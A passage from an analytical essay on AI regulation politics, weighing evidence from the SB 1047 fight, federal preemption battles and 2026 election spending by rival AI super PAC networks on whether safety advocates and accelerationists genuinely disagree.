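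Astral Codex Ten first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million of equity, then corrected this in a footnote. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less. The $20 million figure came from Hendrycks, who says he turned down that much equity in xAI, which he also advises. TIME reported that he said he was paid $1 a year there and held no shares, again to avoid conflicts of interest.

If the xAI figure is right, it is the largest sacrifice by anyone in this dispute, but he is the only source for it. The Gray Swan stake is better documented but harder to value, because the company was so new. He gave it up only after the accusation, when keeping it would have damaged both the bill and his reputation. Someone who wanted influence more than money might have done the same. The divestment is therefore moderate evidence that he was sincere, and strong evidence against the charge that he supported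 the bill to sell software. He still advises a company in the race he warns about, much as Torres would expect.

### Employees against their employers

In early September around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly backed the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that the most powerful models “may soon pose severe risks”. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put the number at 113 and cited a count in which 19 worked for Google DeepMind, 15 for OpenAI and 3 for Meta, all companies that opposed the bill.

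Those 37 people are the relevant signatories. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also signed, but his employer had already told Newsom nearly the same thing. Kokotajlo, Saunders and Leike had left OpenAI, so they had no job there to lose. An OpenAI employee who signed by name was contradicting the company's leadership less than three weeks after it had opposed the bill, and could expect to keep working under that leadership. However, some people signed anonymously, and it is unclear how many of the 37 did.

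The employees also held shares or hoped to, and a strict law could in theory have reduced the value of those shares. But one signature was so unlikely to change Newsom's mind that this hardly counts as a cost. The bill would also have benefited them by protecting employees who told the state about dangers.

Fifteen people are a tiny part of OpenAI's staff, but Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 people there were still working on AGI safety that August. Nobody has shown that they were the same people. If many of them were, a large share of the company's remaining safety researchers publicly contradicted their employer, which would be much more impressive than 15 employees from across the company doing so.

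### Professors on both sides

Wiener's office announced the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a California State Senate press release that called them the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, praised Andrew Ng's argument against the bill and said the bill would “essentially kill open source AI”, in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford attacked the bill in an op-ed, and a journalist quoted by Astral Codex Ten pointed out that she had founded a billion-dollar AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz.

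LeCun and Li therefore had an interest in the outcome, although both may have sincerely believed what they said. Hinton, who had left Google, and Bengio had no obvious interest and made no obvious sacrifice. Their support for the bill shows only that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. That disagreement counts against the view that the two camps hold the same picture of AI and differ only in mood.

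### Whether the bill was an attempt at regulatory capture

The bill's thresholds would have exempted smaller developers, which is hard to reconcile with many opponents' claim that large AI companies secretly wanted it. That would have been regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that protect established firms, usually because small competitors can't afford to comply. A startup that spent $99 million on training a model would have had no obligations under these rules, while Google would have needed a safety plan and an annual audit. The state agency could have changed the number of operations that triggered the law, but it couldn't have lowered the $100 million spending threshold.

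A more careful version of the objection is that the bill would have hurt startups indirectly. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that the bill would make advanced AI less accessible to startups and academics. If Meta had stopped releasing its models for fear of liability, small companies that build on them would have suffered. This is a reasonable worry about the bill's effects, but it isn't evidence of a plot, since Meta was fighting the bill.

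Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, although they could all have afforded to comply and capture theory predicts that they would have welcomed it. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry to defeat it. The two laboratories that supported it, xAI and Anthropic, were much smaller than Google and Meta. Anthropic may have hoped to raise the costs of less careful rivals, but the only rivals the bill covered were other large developers.

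Astral Codex Ten also used share prices to check whether investors expected the bill to hurt AI companies. It reported that on the day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law. If the law would have made AI companies 3 percent less valuable, the veto should have raised their shares by about 1 percent. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about half a percent on average, the same as the overall market, and the blog concluded that investors did not expect the bill to do much harm. But shares often move by 1 percent for no particular reason, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares, so the test can rule out only very large damage.

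If the blog is right, investors didn't believe the opponents' predictions of disaster. But the law would also have cost AI companies little, so Musk and Anthropic could support it at little expense.

### Which account the fight supports

SB 1047 never became law, so Musk and Anthropic never had to pay to comply with it. They accepted the risk of having to pay, but we can't know whether they would have complied willingly or looked for exemptions. Hendrycks's stake was gone and the employees had annoyed their employers whether or not Newsom signed the bill. The best evidence of conviction therefore comes from fewer than forty people, and the companies' support adds a little to it.

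The interest account explains most of the opposition to SB 1047 and can explain Anthropic's position. It does not easily explain the positions of Musk, Hendrycks, or the employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. On balance, the case favours the real-divide account over the interest account, perhaps by 2 or 3 to 1. The ratio would be higher if the companies' positions on the bill had matched their stated views, but OpenAI professed a commitment to safety and lobbied against the bill alongside Meta.

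Three of the largest AI companies tried to kill the bill, which also weakens the shared-function version. Companies that profit from seeming dangerous might have been expected to welcome a modest law that officially recognized the danger. Some left-wing critics of the industry noticed the fight. Astral Codex Ten quotes the socialist magazine Jacobin describing it as “capitalism versus humanity”, with the bill's supporters on the side of humanity. According to the blog, safety advocates had finally shown they would stand up to big technology companies.

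The fight over SB 1047 does not weaken the version of Torres's argument in which the two sides share a vision, and one of the bill's critics gave it some support. After the veto, Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Astral Codex Ten, urged safety advocates not to join forces with unions and campaigners against disinformation. He described the safety advocates as “pro-science, techno-optimist, anti-stagnation” and wary of massive state intervention in the economy, and he hoped the two sides could be friends.

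## The fight over federal preemption: allies lost and gained

Federal preemption would let a national law or order override state AI laws, and the fight over it gave both safety advocates and accelerationists reason to fall out with old allies. After the SB 1047 veto, Dean Ball advised safety advocates not to join forces with unions. Within fourteen months, two safety groups had joined the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), Greenpeace and several anti-nuclear campaigns in signing a letter to Congress against preemption. Many accelerationists wanted preemption badly enough to quarrel over it with Steve Bannon and other populists who supported the same president.

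### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's budget bill, and few people noticed. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known the ban was in it.

Senators turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money, but disagreed about how much money. Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reported that states with AI rules would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the language held $42 billion in broadband grants hostage. A state could afford to lose access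 to the AI fund, but probably not to the broadband grants.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who leads the committee, tried to rescue the provision through a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including those protecting children and Tennessee's law against AI copies of musicians' voices. Critics thought the exemptions would have little effect. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) explains that states might still have been unable to enforce any rule that put an “undue or disproportionate burden” on AI systems. Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, and she abandoned the deal. After four in the morning on 1 July, senators, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The one vote against removal came from Thom Tillis, who opposed the whole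 budget bill.

The moratorium was closer to passing than the vote suggests. A reporter quoted in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* had counted three likely Republican opponents that night, and Cruz claimed the compromise would have “passed easily” if Blackburn had stuck to it. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, agreed that it had seemed likely to survive just hours earlier. Once senators knew it would lose, they had nothing to gain by voting for it. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the defeat to a small Republican rebellion, a slim majority and united Democrats. The 99 votes are therefore evidence that a handful of Republicans defied their party's leaders, not that almost the whole Senate had turned against the AI industry.

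### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress can hardly refuse to pass. Trump endorsed this. Senator Markey's office (2025) circulated a letter asking Democrats to oppose the entire bill if necessary. More than 290 state lawmakers from both parties also objected, as MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, reported in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. Scalise gave up about five months after preemption's first defeat.

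Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with “onerous” AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a “minimally burdensome national standard”, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as already void. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the Justice Department's and Musk's xAI's challenges to the original. The order may therefore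 have put pressure on states without a judge ever confirming that it was lawful, though Colorado also faced xAI's lawsuit.

### From three years to a floor

The proposals in Congress grew narrower in 2026. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. It also contained federal provisions, including some that would codify existing programmes (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), whereas the moratorium had contained none.

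Supporters of preemption had a reasonable case, because AI systems operate across state borders and a few large states could end up setting rules for everyone. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. According to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, opponents answered that very few of those laws regulate anything, and that drafters had deliberately made those few compatible. The number of bills doesn't settle the argument, because it doesn't show whether obeying one law makes it harder for a company to obey another.

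Obernolte and Trahan came back in July with the FRONTIER Act. It would have applied only to developers using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, the same threshold as SB 1047, and required them to undergo independent audits and report safety incidents. It would have barred states from adding obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but let them keep their laws protecting minors and their rules for businesses that use AI.

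Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan proposed to turn the ban on extra state rules into "floor preemption", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. If the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, for example, a state could still require a report within three days but could not allow 30. For a company hoping for one national standard, this is little better than having no federal law. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan might go ahead without him.

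Butler discussed preemption on a panel the same day with Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator. None of them was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law soon, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

### Who signed with whom

Three public letters give a fairer picture of the coalitions than any journalist's selection of quotations. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) argues against including preemption in the defence bill. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) argues for preemption. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) addresses employers' use of AI and asks that any federal law be “a floor,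 not a ceiling”.

| Letter | Safety groups | Critics of present-day AI harms | Unions | Free-market and industry groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against preemption, November 2025 | Encode AI, Alliance for Secure AI | AI Now Institute, Data & Society, DAIR | SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, AFT | None |
| For temporary preemption, January 2026 | None | None | None | Build American AI, NetChoice, CCIA, Americans for Tax Reform |
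| For worker protections, May 2026 | ARI, Encode AI, Future of Life Institute | Data & Society | AFL-CIO, SEIU, AFT | None |

Hanna had said that neither doomers nor boosters were against building AI, yet her institute, DAIR, now opposed the same measure as two safety groups. Beyond Nuclear, the Ohio Nuclear Free Network and two local campaigns against data centres also signed, and they are unlikely allies for anyone who wants humanity to use far more energy.

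This is easy to overstate. The November letter has well over 200 signatories, who didn't choose each other and may never have met. Most of it is about discrimination, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children, and it mentions biological weapons once, at the end of a list. Encode AI had used similar arguments in June, when it warned of "harms that are already happening" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. We can't tell from the letters whether safety groups care about these harms or have found that citing them persuades senators better than warning of extinction.

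Safety groups' allies on the right opposed the same industry, but their views were even further from those of the safety groups. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast and has written a book against transhumanism, told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors" possible. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, said evangelical opposition came from the belief that nothing should supersede people made in God's image. MIRI holds nearly the opposite view, that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy. Roger McNamee, an investor who also criticises the AI companies, told Woolf that the companies had started talking about p(doom) because they needed to raise trillions of dollars.

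### What preemption cost the accelerationists

The populists' main opponents in the White House were David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, and Michael Kratsios, another technology adviser. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the vote as a loss for Silicon Valley leaders and the officials who had pushed the moratorium. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, called the moratorium "AI amnesty" on Bannon's show. He also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Sacks, Cruz and others, according to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*.

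Woolf puts Andreessen, Musk and Cruz on one side of this rift and Bannon, Greene and Tucker Carlson on the other. AI was one cause, but the populists were also angry about strikes on Iran, the government's refusal to release its files on Jeffrey Epstein, and visas for foreign engineers. Some had attacked Sriram Krishnan's appointment as an AI adviser before Trump took office. Pursuing preemption made the quarrel worse, but Bannon would probably not have been friendly with Sacks and Andreessen even if they hadn't pursued it.

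Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* claims a larger loss. Trump had endorsed preemption shortly after a White House visit by Nathan Leamer, whose group is funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. When the attempt to put preemption in the defence bill failed, Transformer concluded that the industry had wasted political capital and that Trump would be wary of such advice in future. That forecast doesn't seem to have come true. Trump soon signed the executive order, and his administration fought state laws throughout 2026. Accelerationists kept their influence over the White House on this issue despite their losses in Congress.

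The accelerationists' best-documented loss is that the proposed terms of preemption became less favourable to them. Supporters of preemption first sought to block state rules for ten years without any federal rules in their place. By the time of the defence bill, Leamer was endorsing a framework that would have looked too expansive six months earlier, and the FRONTIER Act combined preemption with compulsory audits. The coalition's two victories explain only some of this retreat, because the move to a floor came after an election that Democrats won. Accelerationists kept pressing for preemption rather than giving it up to please the populists, and Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman were among those who pledged $200 million to political groups that would target sceptical politicians.

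The interest account predicts this persistence just as confidently as the real-divide account does.

### What the alliance cost safety advocates

Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator on the panel, suffered the most concrete loss on the other side, losing both a bill and the administration's support. A Republican and former Google sales manager, he wrote a 2026 bill that would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that the bill was “unfixable”, and the bill went no further. But in June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to introduce the bill again.

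Fiefia's case shows that a politician could suffer politically for favouring safety rules, but the White House objected to his bill rather than his allies, so the case does not show that the alliance with unions or populists caused the loss. The 17 Republican governors who opposed the moratorium gave even less weight to the supposed choice between loyalty and regulation. Their letter praised Trump's vision of "American AI dominance" while asking Congress to drop the provision.

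Safety groups took a different risk when they signed the May 2026 letter on workers. The letter accused the administration of “doing the bidding of tech oligarchs”, which was awkward for ARI, a bipartisan organisation that needs Republican votes. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. Any damage was evidently limited, because House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that November, with a Texas Republican as one of its leaders. Coverage of the fight focused on votes rather than donations, so it is weak evidence of whether any safety group lost a funder.

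The opponents of preemption also had to decide what they would accept in exchange for it. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower advocates strongly supported a federal law protecting employees of AI companies, much as Kokotajlo and his colleagues had requested in 2024. But the coalition rejected any deal that traded this law for preemption, both on principle and because protection is less useful to employees if there are no state AI laws whose violation they can report. Refusing the trade might have lost them a law they wanted, but Congress could still pass it separately.

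### Whether the family closed ranks

In the preemption fight, safety groups sided with unions, environmentalists and religious conservatives against accelerationists. If both camps belonged to the same pro-growth, pro-technology movement, we might expect them to unite against outsiders trying to restrict technology. Nor did any safety group join the free-market groups, which would be natural partners if the movement were libertarian and pro-capitalist, as Torres describes it.

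In the moratorium's case, however, this isn't evidence for or against Torres's shared vision, because a ban on all state AI regulation would have blocked laws about catastrophic risk, which fall under Torres's exception.

The letter on workers is more useful evidence, because surveillance and discrimination by employers lie outside the exception. Three safety groups sided with the AFL-CIO on an issue where libertarians would usually side with employers. But they may have been returning a favour to unions that had helped them against preemption, and they gave up little by signing. Suppose a group that shared the accelerationists' economic views would sign such a letter 30 percent of the time to keep its allies, and a group that didn't would sign it 60 percent of the time. Each signature is then 2-to-1 evidence that the values differ. Because the three organisations talk to each other, their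 signatures together are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

The alliance is stronger evidence against the claim that both camps serve the industry. It lasted from the summer of 2025 until at least the following May, included people trying to stop data centres, and helped to defeat a measure that Bloomberg Government called the top priority of major technology companies. Becker could still say that safety advocates advertise AI's power elsewhere, but they don't do so in these letters, which are mostly about products that are biased, careless or dangerous to children. The fight is also evidence against the view that the camps differ only in mood, which predicts no lasting conflict over policy. However, governors and child-safety campaigners did much of the fighting, so not all of it was between doomers and accelerationists.

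Alliances of convenience are a good explanation for most of what happened. Governors defended their own powers, Blackburn defended Nashville's musicians and unions defended jobs. Opponents of the June 2026 draft also had different reasons. Demand Progress and its allies objected that the draft would disable the only authorities enforcing AI rules, while a safety group complained that it did too little about the “dangers of advanced AI”, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

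That difference would matter if Congress offered safety groups a strict federal law on catastrophic risk in return for abolishing state rules on hiring software and chatbots. The groups would have to either give up a law they badly want or show that they valued their allies' causes only while they needed the votes. They didn't face this choice with the FRONTIER Act, because it left states free to protect minors and to regulate businesses that use AI.

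## Election spending in 2025 and 2026

Eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, a group of technology investors and executives set up a fund called Leading the Future to influence the next congressional elections. Fortune (2025) reported that it would start work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and would try to counter researchers such as Hinton and Bengio who were arguing for regulation. Safety advocates set up their own network, Public First, in response a few months later. By the end of June 2026, the two had spent more than $20 million on opposite sides of a single House primary.

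### The two networks and their donors

A super PAC is a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to help or hurt candidates, provided it does not give money to their campaigns or coordinate with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A nonprofit registered under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code does not have to report its donors, and it can give money to a super PAC, which then reports only the nonprofit as the donor. Both networks include super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits.

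Leading the Future wants a single, light federal framework that overrides state laws. Its lead committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Molly White's *Leading the Future* tracker at Citation Needed lists the donors from FEC records. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and the same again in February 2026. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. These four people supplied $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs raised.

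The network had announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised much more, over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be money held by its nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't name its donors, and some may be unpaid pledges.

Public First wants stricter rules and opposes preemption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. Two former congressmen founded it, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a nonprofit called Public First Action supplies much of the money. At the end of June, the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another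 $20 million in July, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC. Most of the nonprofit's other donors are anonymous.

### How much each side spent

According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit carried after the election, Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The first figure comes from Public First itself.

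Counts based on federal filings are lower. Sledge (2026) found in The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. TechCrunch attributed $27.4 million of this to Leading the Future, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. That leaves about $23 million for Public First. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent a further $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million, according to The Intercept's analysis as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026).

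According to White's tracker, Leading the Future spent a final total of $37.3 million for or against candidates for Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the tracker also put spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million. That leaves at most $42 million for Public First and every smaller group.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
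|---|---|---|
| Total according to Bloomberg | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own figure) |
| Spending on candidates for Congress, from federal filings | About $37 million | Between $24 million and $42 million |
| Candidates elected, according to Bloomberg | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The higher totals probably include spending that does not count as supporting or opposing a candidate for Congress. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida, and Public First gave $3 million to another committee that supported Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047. Consultants and issue advertising may account for more of the difference. Public First's claim to have outspent its rival could be true, but it depends on the group's own accounting.

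### Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary in June effectively decides who wins. Think Big spent heavily to defeat him, and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent even more to elect him.

Bloomberg reported $8 million spent against Bores and $15 million for him, a total of $23 million, while Sledge found a total of $21.3 million. White's tracker lists $8.2 million against him, close to Bloomberg's figure, so almost all the difference between the totals must be in the money for him, which would be about $13 million by Sledge's count.

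The lower figure fits the filings better. A National Public Radio report carried by WYSU (2026) cited a count of $16.6 million for all of Public First's congressional spending by 22 June, just before the vote. If $15 million of that had gone to Bores, only $1.6 million would have been left for all other races, but Public First had already spent more than that on Representative Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina. Bloomberg may have included last-minute spending, or advertising by the nonprofit that did not have to appear in the same records.

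Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally in Congress by beating Bores. It may have wanted to make an example of him. White's tracker shows no spending against any other candidate for Congress, and the network copied its methods from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC known for punishing politicians who favoured regulation. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who thought the aim was to intimidate lawmakers into “not sticking their necks out on AI safety”. If so, the spending had some unwelcome results. Bores told The Intercept that it had drawn attention to AI as an issue, and Public First raised $20 million in ten days around the primary.

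This race is very hard to reconcile with the mood-only version of the two-faces thesis, because wealthy people in both camps spent money to get Bores, the author of an AI law, into Congress or keep him out. The $8 million spent against him is also evidence against the shared-function version, though it would be stronger evidence if the industry kept spending like this. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028, but it has been involved in only one election so far.

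### Safe seats and likely winners

At least 85 percent of Leading the Future's candidates won, compared with 59 percent of Public First's. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, which makes its rate less impressive. Two of its races, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, were undecided when Bloomberg published its count, so its final number of winners is between 41 and 43.

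The New York Times calculated that the two networks had spent $52.6 million on seats unlikely to change parties, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. Such seats can still have competitive primaries, and Sledge found that most of the primary money went to races in doubt. Bores was running for a safe seat, so the fight over him presumably accounts for about two-fifths of that $52.6 million. The networks were much more cautious in the general election, and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races there.

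Leading the Future sometimes supported candidates who disagreed with it. Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, had called the attempt to put preemption in the defence bill "outrageous". Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* reported that Think Big still spent about $292,000 on advertisements supporting her. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom the network helped in Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules after he won.

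The choice of Hoyle favours the interest account, because it probably makes more sense for a group seeking access to likely winners than for one trying to fill Congress with accelerationists. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, offered a more principled explanation, saying that a federal AI law needs 60 Senate votes and therefore a broad coalition. An accelerationist who sincerely wanted one national rulebook would need Democrats too, though it's still odd to start with one who had attacked the idea.

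Public First's choices match its stated aims better. Wiener, Bores and Manny Rutinel of Colorado had all written state AI laws, and Wiener and Rutinel won. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. But Public First also helped Foushee beat a progressive challenger. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so the group would have had reason to build a relationship with her whatever she believed.

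Voters had become hostile to the industry by November, which makes the effect of either network's money hard to isolate. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of them said AI would do society more harm than good. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to opposition to data centres. Leading the Future's largest general election spending was about $5 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Yet most of the Republicans Public First supported in close races also lost, so party mattered at least as much as AI policy.

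### A tenth of one percent

Forbes estimates Brockman's fortune at $25.5 billion, according to CzechCrunch's *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není*. The $25 million that he and his wife gave Leading the Future is about 0.1 percent of that, while Kokotajlo had risked 85 percent of his family's wealth.

Brockman could also have expected a financial return. Suppose a strict AI law would reduce his fortune by 5 percent, or about $1.3 billion. A gift of $25 million would pay for itself if it made the law 2 percentage points less likely. The gift is consistent with a sincere belief in light regulation, but he might well have made it even if he cared only about his shares.

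Andreessen and Horowitz gave more, but the $50 million they put into the network was less than half of their political spending. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

Amodei's $1 million is no more of a sacrifice than Brockman's gift, since both men own large stakes in leading AI companies. The terms of Anthropic's $40 million are more interesting. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said Public First Action could not use either donation to influence the election of any candidate. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had given the opposite impression in February.

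The restriction is real, but if Anthropic paid for Public First Action's educational work, the nonprofit could spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the quarter of the Bores primary, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic did not pay for the campaign to elect Bores, but its donation probably made that campaign easier to fund.

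Anthropic (2026) wrote in its February announcement that the policies it supported would mean “more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less”. By July it wanted governments to be able to fine AI companies and to slow or block the release of dangerous models. Such rules could cost Anthropic a great deal. But it also asked for tighter chip export controls, which would hurt its Chinese competitors, and a reputation for caution helps it recruit. Some critics suspect that Anthropic is promoting policies that benefit its business, according to White's page on the Public First network.

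The best evidence of conviction among the donors comes from much smaller gifts. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First's super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, though this may include Amodei's $1 million. Any OpenAI employee who contributed was publicly funding the opponents of a network that the company's president had helped fund, and no such gift could change the law enough to make its donor richer. However, Axios gives only a combined total, and OpenAI employees may have contributed very little of it.

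Public First's anonymous donors are harder to judge because nobody outside the organisation knows how rich they are or what they might gain. Their anonymity does remove one selfish reason for giving, which is public admiration.

### Brockman and Conway stop giving

Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. In May 2026 OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about its links to the network. On 1 June, OpenAI tried to distance itself from the network, saying in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group spoke for the company.

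Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane advised on creating the network, and that in a May text message Nathan Leamer of Build American AI named OpenAI as one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money.

The protests grew after Bores lost. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal Slack messages. According to a summary by Emarat Al Youm (2026), staff warned in these messages that the network was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive people to Anthropic. At the end of September, Brockman told staff that it had become “so much of a distraction for people here” and that he had no plans to give more. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) also reported the decision.

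Brockman could have afforded the second gift as easily as the first, but it would have lost him more goodwill among employees whom OpenAI could not easily replace. As the interest account predicts, he stopped supporting the network when the likely loss of goodwill grew, and he did not say that he had changed his mind about regulation. A sincere accelerationist might have done the same, though, if he thought that keeping OpenAI's researchers would do more for AI than winning a few more primaries.

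The employees' motives are mixed too. Light regulation might raise the value of the shares many of them own, so their protest is some evidence that they were not thinking only of money. But losing staff to a rival is a commercial worry. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said he disliked many things he had heard about the network, a milder position than wanting strict AI laws.

Ron Conway probably left the network more because of party politics than because of AI. He had given $500,000 in October 2025 and was the network's only named Democratic funder, according to Bloomberg. In mid-October 2026 he said through a spokesman that he would not give again, and he started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats. According to White's final count, the network spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.3 million supporting Democrats, and the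 $8.2 million opposing Bores.

Gerut (2024) reported in *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies* that Conway had earlier cut ties with Fairshake when it decided to support the Republican running against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. His two exits suggest that party loyalty can outweigh a commitment to light regulation, which neither the two-faces thesis nor its rivals allow for. He gave up little by leaving either time, so the exits don't show how strong that loyalty is.

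### “Unabashed promoters of AI”

Bloomberg describes the two networks as “unabashed promoters of AI” that depend largely on technology money, and the description fits their main donors. When Anthropic announced its second gift, it said it looked forward to AI delivering “a century of progress in a decade” and extending human lifespans, and that it wanted America to stay ahead of its rivals. Andreessen shares much of this outlook. Neither network campaigned for anything like MIRI's ban.

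The donors therefore fought over how closely the government should supervise companies that both sides want to succeed. That fits Torres's account of a shared vision as well as it fits the account of a real divide. We also learn little from the election about safety advocates who want to stop the companies altogether, because Public First asked candidates for much less.

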